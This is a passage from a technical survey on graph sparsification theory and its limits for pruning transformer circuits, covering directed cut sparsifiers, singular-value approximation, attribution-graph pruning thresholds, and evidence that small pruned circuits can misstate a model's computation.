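parameters has, with high probability, a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$ on all $m$ training inputs. The error is the length of the difference between the two output vectors, divided by the length of the original output. In this formula $h$ is the largest layer width, and $c$ measures how much the ReLUs shrink the signal. Depth enters through a sum and a factor of $d^2$ instead of a product over layers. An unfavorable network could still have tiny interlayer cushions, but the bound uses their measured values, not the worst conceivable ones.

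Even so, the bound is loose. Arora, Ge and colleagues calculated each layer's term for VGG-19, omitting constants, logarithms and the depth factor. In several later layers the term was 1% to 3% of the actual parameter count, but in the fourth and sixth layers it was 437% and 586%. Restoring just the depth factor, $19^2 = 361$, raises the bound above the actual count in every layer they list.

Noise stability probably does not protect pruned circuits either. Random projection removes no edges and its errors behave like random noise, whereas ablating chosen edges produces a systematic error. On the IOI task, for example, the replacement signals differ from the originals in directions that carry information about names. Later layers may well amplify those directions, because that is how the model does the task.

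### Sparsifying sums of nonlinear functions

Spectral sparsification preserves a sum of squares, and the same sampling approach works for some other functions. Jambulapati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsifying generalized linear models*, study sums of the form

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\langle a_i, x\rangle),$$

where each $f_i$ is a nonnegative function of one number and each $a_i$ is a fixed vector in $n$ dimensions. A graph's quadratic form is the case in which $f_i(z) = z^2$ and each $a_i$ compares the two ends of an edge. With $f_i(z) = |z|$, the sum becomes $\sum w_{uv}|x_u - x_v|$, which cut sparsifiers preserve.

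They prove that a reweighted sum with about $n/\varepsilon^2$ terms, up to logarithmic factors, stays within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of $F(x)$ for every $x$ on which $F(x)$ lies in a chosen range. Widening the range increases the number of terms only slowly. The theorem puts two conditions on $h_i = \sqrt{f_i}$, with positive constants $L$, $c$ and $\theta$ that are the same for all the functions:

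- $|h_i(z) - h_i(z')| \le L\,h_i(z - z')$ for all $z$ and $z'$, so similar inputs give similar values.
- $h_i(\lambda z) \ge c\,\lambda^{\theta} h_i(z)$ for all $\lambda \ge 1$, so the function keeps growing.

These conditions imply that $f_i(z)$ and $f_i(-z)$ differ by at most a constant factor and that $f_i$ grows no faster than quadratically. The conditions hold for $|z|^p$ with $0 < p \le 2$ and for the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out.

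Without symmetry or limited growth, a sparsifier may need to keep many more terms. For the function that equals $z^2$ for positive $z$ and $|z|$ for negative $z$, Jambulapati and colleagues construct sums whose number of terms is exponential in $n$, and a sparsifier can't drop any of them. For $|z|^p$ with $p > 2$, some sums need at least about $n^{p/2}$ terms.

A layer of neurons with $|z|$ as the activation function and positive outgoing weights would meet the conditions, but the parts of a transformer don't:

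- **MLP blocks.** ReLU is positive at 1 and zero at $-1$, so it isn't even approximately symmetric. GPT-2 uses a smooth variant, GELU, which also takes negative values. Negative outgoing weights would make some terms negative whatever the activation function.
- **Attention.** A head averages vectors from different positions, with weights proportional to $e^{q \cdot k_j}$, where the query $q$ and the key $k_j$ both depend on the input. Each term therefore involves products of input coordinates and a denominator shared with all the other terms, so it isn't a function of a single $\langle a_i, x\rangle$.
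- **Layer normalisation.** Before each component reads the residual stream, this step subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The denominator again depends on every coordinate. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, which violates the growth condition.

Even if each layer met the conditions for a guarantee by itself, errors could still grow when layers are stacked. The next layer combines the approximate sums with positive and negative weights, so cancellation can turn small relative errors into large ones, as it does in CoreNet. An output bound for a pruned transformer would have to control that growth through the residual stream. It would also have to limit how sensitive attention and layer normalisation are to errors in their inputs, which none of the theorems described here does.

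## Directed edges: when no sparsifier exists and what can be kept instead

Besides being nonlinear, a feedforward network differs from the graphs in these theorems because its signals travel one way. An undirected cut counts an edge whichever way a signal crosses it. If a cut counts only the edges that leave a set of nodes, some dense graphs have no sparsifier, including a single fully connected layer.

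### Why a fully connected layer has no directed cut sparsifier

The value of a directed cut, $w(S, \bar S)$, is the total weight of the edges from nodes in $S$ to nodes outside it. *Sparsification of Directed Graphs via Cut Balance* (Cen, Cheng et al., 2020) defines a directed cut sparsifier as a graph that keeps this value within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ for every $S$.

Take a layer with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and a positive weight on each of its $n^2$ edges. For any edge $u \to v$, let $S$ contain $u$ and every output except $v$. Outputs have no outgoing edges, and $v is the only output outside $S$, so $u \to v$ is the only edge that leaves $S$. Dropping it would reduce the value of the cut to 0, and no reweighting of the other edges could repair this. The same argument works for every edge, so a sparsifier must keep all $n^2$ of them.

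With inputs $a, b, c$ and outputs $x, y, z$, the set that isolates $a \to x$ is $S = \{a, y, z\}$:

| | to $x$ | to $y$ | to $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| from $a$ | leaves $S$ | stays inside | stays inside |
| from $b$ | stays outside | enters $S$ | enters $S$ |
| from $c$ | stays outside | enters $S$ | enters $S$ |

If all weights are 1, deleting $a \to x$ reduces the directed cut from 1 to 0 but the undirected cut only from 5 to 4. With 768 inputs and 768 outputs, one edge leaves $S$ and 588,289 enter it, so the same deletion reduces the undirected cut by less than 0.0002%.

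Every directed cut in the layer is the sum of a rectangular block of the weight matrix, formed by some of the inputs and some of the outputs. A single entry is also a block, so a sparsifier that preserves every directed cut cannot remove any entry. The same holds for a network of many fully connected layers, because adding all the later layers to $S$ isolates each edge in the same way.

A transformer's computational graph is less extreme, because most of its edges skip over other components. If component $c$ lies between $u$ and $v$, then $u \to c$ or $c \to v$ also leaves any set that contains $u$ but not $v$. So an edge can be the only one in a cut only if no component lies between its endpoints. The coarse graph of GPT-2 Small has 289 such edges: 12 from the input to the first heads, 144 from heads to the MLP block in their layer, 132 from MLP blocks to the next layer's heads, and 1 from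 the last MLP block to the output. A directed cut sparsifier must keep all of them, whatever their weights.

If all weights are 1, a sparsifier must keep many more edges. Let $h$ be a head, $M$ the MLP block in its layer and $g$ a head in the next layer. One cut contains only $h \to M$, and another contains $h \to M$ and $h \to g$. A sparsifier without $h \to g$ would have to give $h \to M$ a weight of at most $1 + \varepsilon$ for the first cut and at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$ for the second, which is impossible if $\varepsilon < 1/3$. For the same reason, it must keep the edges from the last layer's heads to the output. This brings the total it must keep to 1,885 edges, more than the 1,041 in the hand-built IOI circuit.

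### Which kinds of edge count can be sparsified

Directed cuts are one case of a more general problem. Each node is labeled 1 if it is in $S$ and 0 if it isn't, and a rule determines which edges to count from the labels of their ends. An ordinary cut counts edges labeled $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, while a directed cut counts only $(1,0)$. *Sparsification of Two-Variable Valued CSPs* (Filtser and Krauthgamer, 2015) classifies all 16 such rules and proves that sparsifiers with $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ edges always exist unless the rule counts exactly one of the four label combinations, as a directed cut does.

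So direction is not the underlying cause. Sparsifiers exist for the total weight of edges with at least one end in $S$, which includes three of the four ways an edge's ends can lie inside or outside $S$, but in general they don't exist for the total weight of edges with both ends in $S$, even though that rule also treats the two ends alike. The set $\{u, v\}$ isolates the edge between $u$ and $v$, just as the earlier set isolated an edge of the layer.

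For the rules that do allow sparsification, the proof splits every node into a sending copy and a receiving copy. Each edge $u \to v$ becomes an undirected edge from the sending copy of $u$ to the receiving copy of $v$. Filtser and Krauthgamer assign each copy to a side so that the total for a given rule equals either an ordinary cut of the new graph or half the sum of three such cuts. One undirected sparsifier of the new graph therefore works for all of these rules.

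A directed cut can also be written in terms of totals that this sparsifier preserves, but one of them has a minus sign:

$$w(S,\bar S) = \tfrac12\big[\text{out}(S) + \text{in}(\bar S) - \text{same}(S)\big].$$

Here $\text{out}(S)$ is the weight of the edges that start in $S$, $\text{in}(\bar S)$ is the weight of those that end outside it, and $\text{same}(S)$ is the weight of those with both ends on the same side. For the cut that isolates $a \to x$, this gives $(3 + 3 - 4)/2 = 1$. The large totals nearly cancel, so small relative errors in them can exceed the cut itself, the same difficulty that CoreNet had with positive and negative inputs. An additive guarantee still holds, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ times the weight of all the edges that start in $S$ or end outside it, which is $5\varepsilon$ in this example.

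*Sparsification of Binary CSPs* (Butti and Živný, 2019) extends the classification to nodes with more than two states, and its counterexample has the structure of a fully connected layer. If a node can be off, weak or strong, a rule that counts the edges along which the signal weakens has no sparsifier, because when each end is restricted to "off" or "weak", the only combination that counts is weak to off.

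At the other extreme, one strengthened edge can preserve a single cut, as it did for an electrical network with two terminals. In the $3 \times 3$ layer, $a \to x$ with a weight of 9 preserves the cut between the inputs and the outputs. Requiring every node to keep its total weight still allows a graph of three edges, $a \to x$, $b \to y$ and $c \to z$, each of weight 3. That graph doesn't show how the layer mixes its inputs. A useful condition must require more than these totals without requiring every edge to be kept.

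### Balanced and Eulerian graphs

Cen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by limiting how one-sided the cuts can be. Call a graph *$\beta$-balanced* if directed paths lead from every node to every other and

$$w(S,\bar S) \le \beta\, w(\bar S, S) \quad\text{for every } S \text{ other than the empty set and the whole graph}.$$

An undirected graph, with each edge treated as a pair of opposite directed edges, has $\beta = 1$. For larger $\beta$, Cen and colleagues show that Benczúr and Karger's sampling still works if it keeps edges more often, for a total of about $\beta n \log n/\varepsilon^2$ edges. They also prove that the number of edges needed has to grow in proportion to $\beta$.

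A feedforward graph never qualifies because many edges enter the set of outputs but none leave it, which makes $\beta$ infinite. Adding return edges can make the graph *Eulerian*, which means that each node's total incoming and outgoing weights are equal, but the theorem then bounds error relative to cut values that include these artificial edges. In the $3 \times 3$ layer, we can add a node $r$ that receives an edge of weight 3 from each output and sends one of weight 3 to each input. This gives $\beta = 1$, so the theorem applies. However, the cut that isolated $a \to x$ now has a value of 7, of which 6 comes from the artificial edges, so a sparsifier may drop $a \to x$.

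Cuts also carry little information about direction in an Eulerian graph. Equal weight crosses every cut both ways, so each directed cut is exactly half the undirected one. The quadratic form is similarly limited. *Singular Value Approximation and Sparsifying Random Walks on Directed Graphs* (Ahmadinejad, Peebles and colleagues, 2023) points out that a directed cycle has the same quadratic form as an undirected one.

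Directed spectral sparsifiers use two test vectors, one on each side of the matrix. *Almost-Linear-Time Algorithms for Markov Chains and New Spectral Primitives for Directed Graphs* (2016) gave an algorithm that constructs such sparsifiers for Eulerian graphs in nearly linear time. The best size bound in *Better Sparsifiers for Directed Eulerian Graphs* (Sachdeva, Thudi and Zhao, 2023) is roughly $\log^2 n$ times the undirected one. This factor probably makes the bound useless for a graph as small as the coarse graph of GPT-2 Small, which has 158 nodes.

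### Singular-value approximation

Ahmadinejad and colleagues introduced a stronger condition, *singular-value approximation*, that suits layered networks better. Let $W$ be a *doubly stochastic* matrix, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1. A second such matrix $\widetilde W$ approximates it with error $\varepsilon$ if, for all vectors $x$ and $y$,

$$|x^{\top}(\widetilde W - W)y| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big[\|x\|^2 - \|x^{\top}W\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - \|Wy\|^2\Big].$$

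The right-hand side measures how much $W$ shrinks the two vectors. Where $W$ preserves a vector's length, $\widetilde W$ must agree with it exactly.

If every $\widetilde W_i$ approximates $W_i$ in this sense with error $\varepsilon$, then the product of all the $\widetilde W_i$ approximates the product of all the $W_i$ in the same sense, with error $\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2)$. This bound doesn't depend on the number of layers. When the layers are replaced one at a time, each replacement adds an error proportional to the squared length that the signal loses in that layer, and the total loss can't exceed the signal's initial squared length. CoreNet's bound, in contrast, multiplies the errors by a cancellation ratio at every layer.

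Singular-value approximation also provides the intermediate condition that the fully connected layer needed. Suppose all of the layer's weights equal $1/n$. A block made up of a fraction $p$ of the inputs and a fraction $q$ of the outputs contains a share $pq$ of the total weight. Ahmadinejad and colleagues show that an approximation preserves this share to within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

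With $n = 768$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a Ramanujan graph with 63 edges per node is sufficient, and it has about 8% of the original layer's edges. The total weight of a block containing half the inputs and half the outputs changes by at most 25%. For a single edge, the permitted error is about 192 times the edge's weight, so the edge can be missing from the sparse layer.

Ahmadinejad and colleagues prove that the sparse graph must preserve each node's total weight exactly, which rules out ordinary sampling by leverage. Their algorithm instead finds cycles whose edges alternate in direction, such as $a \to x \leftarrow b \to y \leftarrow a$. Deleting $b \to x$ and $a \to y$ and doubling the other two edges leaves the total at every node unchanged. The bound on the sparse graph's size is large, with a factor of $\log^{12} n$ even if running time doesn't matter.

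A real feedforward network may not meet these conditions. ReLUs with a fixed on/off pattern are compatible with them, because they act as a matrix that never lengthens a vector, and the approximation still holds after multiplication by any such matrix. But the original and sparse networks would need the same pattern, and trained layers also have negative weights and amplify some directions. Where a layer lengthens the signal, the right-hand side can be negative, and then no approximation exists. Dividing each layer by its largest amplification factor removes this problem, but converting back to the real output multiplies the error by all of those factors.

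### Attribution graphs

Of the graphs that interpretability researchers draw, attribution graphs come closest to this linear theory. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version developed at Anthropic. The method replaces a model's MLP blocks with a *transcoder*, a separately trained network that imitates the blocks using many *features*. These are units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and only a few are active at a time. For one prompt, the method then freezes the attention patterns and the layer normalisation denominators at their actual values, and adds error nodes to supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, apart from constant terms.

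These graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues prune them as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total absolute weight entering the same target. Call the resulting matrix $A$, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$.
2. Add up the influence along paths of every length: $$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$
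3. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output logits, and keep the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence.
4. Recompute the shares for the remaining graph. Score each edge as its share times the influence of its target, and keep the top edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

The matrix $B$ describes a random walk that starts at an output node and steps backwards, choosing each incoming edge with probability equal to its share. The walk stops at a prompt token or an error node. Since the graph has no cycles, $B_{ts}$ is the probability that a walk from $t$ passes through $s$.

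For example, suppose the output gets 70% of its input from feature $f$ and 30% directly from token $p$, and $f$ gets 60% from $p$ and 40% from token $q$. Then $p$ has influence $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, $q$ has 0.28, and $f$ has 0.7. These add up to 1.7, the average number of steps in a walk.

This pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary and chosen to keep the graphs readable. On one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 80% left 55 nodes, and a threshold of 95% left 236. Their completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger one.

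Pruning that keeps 80% of the total influence can still break more than 20% of the paths. If the average walk has 2.3 steps, the dropped nodes have a combined influence of up to $0.2 \times 2.3 = 0.46$. In the worst case, each walk meets at most one of them, and pruning breaks 46% of the paths by weight.

### How much influence pruning can remove

A rule that applies at every node gives a cleaner bound. Suppose that pruning removes at most a share $\delta$ of the weight entering any node, and that no path has more than $D$ edges. Wherever the walk is, it takes a kept edge next with probability at least $1-\delta$. It therefore completes its whole path on kept edges with probability at least

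$$(1-\delta)^D.$$

With $\delta = 0.02$ and $D = 20$, at least 67% of the influence survives. Guaranteeing 90% at the same depth would require a $\delta$ of about 0.005. The bound is exact if every path has exactly $D$ edges and every node loses exactly $\delta$.

The bound covers all paths together, not each length separately. If the output gets 98% of its input directly from tokens and 2% through a long chain of features, a $\delta$ of 0.02 allows pruning to remove the entire chain.

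The 98% edge threshold in *Circuit Tracing* does not satisfy the per-node condition, because the threshold applies to the whole graph. Suppose again that the average walk has 2.3 steps. The edge scores then add up to 2.3, and pruning can delete edges with a combined score of $0.02 \times 2.3 = 0.046$. A feature with an influence of 0.01 could lose all its inputs. The graph would still show that the feature affects the output but not what activated it, which could be a serious gap if the feature detects something rare and dangerous.

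The global threshold does limit the total loss. A walk's chance of crossing a deleted edge is at most the sum of the deleted scores, so edge pruning keeps at least $1 - 0.046$, or about 95%, of the influence left after node pruning. If every path had 20 edges, the same calculation would guarantee only 60%, compared with 67% under the per-node rule.

Other methods also leave nodes unprotected. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) normalises the importance of the edges at each node but keeps only edges above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.04. At that cutoff, a node with 30 equally important inputs would lose all of them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed cutoff, in graphs for prompts that can exceed 10,000 tokens. Its attribution method doesn't strictly conserve the total contribution from layer to layer, so even the unpruned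 edges need not add up to the quantity being explained.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapt the Anthropic procedure to image generators. They keep the 80% and 98% thresholds but rank nodes separately for the image and text parts of the model, and they never prune error nodes. In their unpruned graph, the signed contributions add up exactly to the target feature's input, apart from a known constant, so they can measure how pruning changes that sum. Pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10, and increased the average relative error by about 4 percentage points.

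The rule in *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the per-node condition. For each target node, it ranks the sources by total influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined influence reaches a threshold. But total influence includes indirect paths, so the threshold doesn't determine what share of its direct input a node loses. *SCAN* also requires $\|A\| < 1$ for the series to converge. This condition is unnecessary in a graph without cycles, where the series has finitely many terms.

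Keeping the largest inputs at each node until they reach 98% would satisfy the condition, but like other pruning without reweighting, it sets no useful limit on size. Sampling with reweighting limits size by drawing $q$ incoming edges at random for each node, with probabilities equal to their shares, and giving each draw a weight of $1/q$. Every node then has at most $q$ inputs, and its influence on the output is correct on average.

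The random error also doesn't grow with depth. Let $p$ be the true influence of some node $s$ on the output. The draws at another node $v$ add a variance of at most $\pi_v\sigma_v^2/q$, where $\pi_v$ is the influence of $v$ and $\sigma_v^2$ measures how much one step from $v$ changes the walk's chance of reaching $s$. The sum of $\pi_v\sigma_v^2$ over all nodes is the variance of a single walk's yes-or-no outcome, $p(1-p)$, so the total variance is at most $p(1-p)/q$. With $q = 100$ draws per node, the standard deviation is at most 0.05 in a graph of any depth. This is a "for each" guarantee with an additive error, so it is of little use for nodes whose influence is well below 0.05.

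### What the influence scores leave out

All these bounds concern absolute influence, so they don't guarantee that pruning preserves the signed sum that determines whether a feature is active. If a feature's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, deleting 2% of the absolute weight can switch it off. Combining nodes can hide the same problem. Mazur and colleagues add up each feature's contributions over all positions in the image or text, and warn that contributions from different positions may cancel.

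The graph is also linear only because so much of the model is frozen. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. It also normally omits features that were inactive because others suppressed them. That suppression is sometimes the main part of the explanation, as when recognising a famous name switches off features that represent being unable to answer. The edges that do appear can be hard to trace back to the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components may contribute to one edge.

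Experiments support the influence scores as a rough guide. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the real model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted influence. When they perturbed the linearised model and the real one in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. A pruned graph that keeps 95% of the influence could therefore predict the effects of an intervention badly.

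### Attention as a flow network

Abnar and Zuidema's *attention flow* method (2020) applies maximum flow to transformers. Its graph has a node for each token position at each layer, and the attention weights are the capacities of the edges between layers. A token's importance to a position in the last layer is the maximum flow between them.

Maximum flow behaves differently from the path sums in $B$. Along a single chain of 20 edges, each with weight 0.5, the maximum flow is 0.5 because the smallest weight sets the limit, while the product of the weights is about one in a million. It isn't clear that either number measures information. A head can copy a token's content without using it up, so attention weights don't act as capacities the way pipe widths do. Attention weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors that the heads move.

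This graph's edges join only neighbouring layers, so for each edge there is a directed cut that no other edge crosses. A directed cut sparsifier must therefore keep every edge whose weight is positive. A text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 edges per layer if each position can attend to itself and everything before it. But a single path with the right capacity is enough to preserve the flow from one token to the output.

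Retraining can make attention sparse when approximation can't. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention edges, until an average of 0.22% remained active. The model's loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Circuits in the retrained model needed up to 100 times fewer edges for some tasks, but they don't describe the original model.

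## Why a small circuit can match the output and misstate the computation

Suppose three edges contribute +5, −5 and +1 to a model's output, which is therefore 1. A circuit that keeps only the third edge also outputs 1, and a reader could conclude from it that the first two edges don't matter. On another input, the first two edges contribute +5 and −3, and the third still contributes +1. The model now outputs 3, but the circuit still outputs 1. If the first two contributed +5 and −7, the model would output −1 and the circuit would get the sign wrong.

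### The error of a pruned sum

Let $c_i(x)$ be the contribution of edge $i$ on input $x$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the circuit keeps the edge and 0 if it doesn't. Zeroing the removed edges changes the output by $\sum_i (1-m_i)\,c_i(x)$. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i (1-m_i)\,c_i\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{i,j}(1-m_i)(1-m_j)\,\mathbb{E}[c_i c_j] = (\mathbf 1-m)^{\top}M\,(\mathbf 1-m),$$

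where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[c_i c_j]$ is the average product of two edges' contributions. With other kinds of ablation, $c_i$ is the difference between the edge's original contribution and its replacement. The formula is exact when the output is a plain sum of contributions, as a logit difference is for the edges into the final output once the layer normalisation is frozen. Deeper in the network it is only an approximation.

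On the first input of the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & -25 & 5\\ -25 & 25 & -5\\ 5 & -5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry is the squared error from removing one edge alone, so a method that scores edges separately would remove the third edge first. If it could keep only one edge, it would keep one of the large ones, for a squared error of 16 or 36. Removing both large edges and keeping the third gives a squared error of $25 + 25 - 2 \cdot 25 = 0$.

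If 1% of inputs are of the second kind, with contributions +5, −3 and +1, the mean squared error of the third edge alone rises only to 0.04. Every other circuit smaller than the full model has an error of about 1 or more, so a search that minimises average error still selects the third edge alone, even though it is badly wrong on the rare inputs. Reweighting that edge hardly helps, because its best multiplier is 1.02.

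The diagonal alone gives little information about the error from removing many edges. If 100 edges each contribute +0.1 or −0.1, their separate squared errors always add up to 1, but the squared error from removing all of them is 0 if half are positive and half negative, and 100 if all have the same sign.

Tan and colleagues' formula for the interaction between two edges gives the same off-diagonal terms. When the performance measure is the squared error of a sum, the interaction on one input is $2c_1c_2$, and its average over inputs is $2M_{12}$. In a real network, the curvature of everything downstream also contributes to the interaction.

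Such interactions can be very large. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed edges from the otherwise intact GPT-2 Small and tested it on the IOI task, where it must choose between two names. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% when they removed either the edge from the input to the first MLP block or an edge from that block to an attention head in layer 10. When they removed both, it fell to 31.3%, well below chance. Testing each edge separately would have suggested that both were dispensable.

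Using information about neighbouring edges seems to help a circuit search, but only slightly in the one direct test so far. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to identify circuit edges in small transformers whose circuits are known by construction. It ranked a true circuit edge above another edge 94.6% of the time in the median test case. When they removed the connections that let the network combine information from different edges, the figure fell to 92.6%.

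Like a Laplacian, the matrix $M$ has a quadratic form that is never negative. But a sparsifier must approximately preserve a quadratic form on every vector, whereas a circuit's score checks the form only on $\mathbf 1 - m$, the vector selected by the search. A low score means that this vector lies close to a direction in which the removed contributions cancel. A network with thousands of edges may have many such directions, and rewarding small circuits can push the search toward them.

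### Weight-sparse transformers

Some recent work tries to make circuits easier to read by changing how the model is trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. Each node in their circuits is a single neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes, so it is much smaller than an attention head.

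For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a target loss. They fixed the removed nodes at their average activations. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. They describe the circuits as both sufficient and necessary, because the circuits still did the tasks after everything else was ablated, and ablating only the circuits made the models do badly.

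Some of these circuits are simple. The one that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal.

Another circuit computes how many brackets should close a list by averaging a "bracket" signal over the preceding text to measure nesting depth. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the unpruned model did fail on long lists. This successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because the mask search did not optimise for it.

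In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the method on models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but further tests suggested that many of them misrepresented the model.

The first test used a nonsense version of a real task. In the real task, the model sees a clause about a named person and must continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have. Finding a small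 circuit that does a task is therefore weak evidence that the model does the task that way.

The circuits for real tasks also differed from the model internally. In the intact model, one attention head attends from the last word back to the name. The pruned circuit kept no nodes for computing where to attend, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only the head's signals that are strong on names and weak elsewhere.

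Pruning changed what other nodes represented. One node was negative on women's names in the pruned model but positive on men's names in the original. A second tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but its value at the final word didn't depend on that name in the original. A third separated questions from statements only after pruning. A researcher who labelled these nodes by studying the pruned model would have described roles they don't have in the original.

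The clearest failure came from a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI). Each prompt names two people, and the model should continue with "him" or "her" to match the first person's gender. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The model itself was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the opposite of the second person's gender.

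The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, which means they were using the second rule. The pruning prompts didn't distinguish between the two rules. Better prompts would have exposed this error, but an auditor won't always know which prompts are missing.

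These results don't apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. The replication set removed nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher thought in hindsight that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The researcher blames the pruning method and thinks the results leave open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. Settling that would require comparing circuit sizes again with a pruning method that finds faithful circuits.

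### How layer normalisation helps small circuits

Layer normalisation gives a pruned model another way to match the output. Before computing its logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Pruning removes most of what the components write to the stream, so the stream shrinks and the model divides by a smaller number.

Suppose the stream in the full model has length 10 and many nodes together write 2 units in the direction of the right answer. After normalisation, that direction has a strength of $2/10 = 0.2$. A circuit keeps a few of these nodes, which write only 0.3 units, but its stream has length 1, so the normalised strength is $0.3/1 = 0.3$. This is higher than in the full model, even though the circuit has lost 85% of the original signal.

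Layer normalisation reweights the circuit as a side effect of pruning. It multiplies everything by one factor, which depends on the prompt and on what the search removed, whereas a sparsifier chooses a weight for each edge it keeps.

To prevent this, the researcher recorded the normalisation factors in the full model and used them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On IOI, they did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of the two models tested, but worse in the smaller one. Freezing the normalisation therefore prevents this particular problem but does not make the circuits reliably faithful.

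### Circuits that survive every choice of ablation

If the removed edges don't matter, putting some of them back shouldn't matter either. In the opening example, restoring only the first edge changes the circuit's output from 1 to 6, so that edge does matter. This suggests a stricter test, in which the output must stay nearly the same whichever of the removed parts are ablated.

For a plain sum, it's easy to work out what this test requires. Let $R$ be the set of removed edges, and restore each of them to a strength $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The error is then $\sum_{i\in R}(1-r_i)\,c_i$. Let $P$ be the total of the positive contributions in $R$, and $N$ the total size of the negative ones. An adversary who restores all the negative edges and ablates all the positive ones creates an error of $P$, and the opposite choice creates an error of $N$. If no choice may cause an error above $\delta$,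 then $P$ and $N$ can each be at most $\delta$, and

$$\sum_{i \in R} |c_i| = P + N \le 2\delta.$$

The test therefore limits the absolute contributions of the removed edges, and absolute contributions cannot cancel. For a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the removed edges can account for at most $2\varepsilon/\Delta$ of the absolute total, where $\Delta$ is the cancellation ratio from CoreNet's error bound. In the opening example, $\Delta$ is 11, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the circuit could drop less than 2% of the absolute total and would have to keep all three edges.

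Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a method around this requirement. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 active pieces, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A second network gives every piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. The strength of the piece may then be

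$$g + (1-g)\,r \quad\text{for any } r \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

so an essential piece always has full strength, while an unimportant one may have any strength at all. Ideally, the model's output would stay nearly the same for every combination of the $r$ values. Since nobody can test them all, training uses random values together with values that an adversary chooses by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

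Bushnaq and colleagues also applied this test to circuits for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her", once with all the other pieces ablated and once with the random and adversarial choices. The table shows the probability of "her" for both circuits.

| How the other pieces are treated | Circuit from ordinary pruning (6 pieces) | Circuit from adversarial pruning (150 pieces) |
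|---|---|---|
| All ablated | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Strengths chosen by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two plausible pathways. One carries the information that the princess is female, and the other detects a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. Bushnaq and colleagues found nearly the same pathways among the strongest in the larger circuit, so the small circuit does contain real pathways. But it leaves out the pieces that suppress other predictions, and it would mislead a researcher into thinking that only six pieces are important. Pruning with random strengths alone gave a circuit of 14 pieces, which also failed against the adversary.

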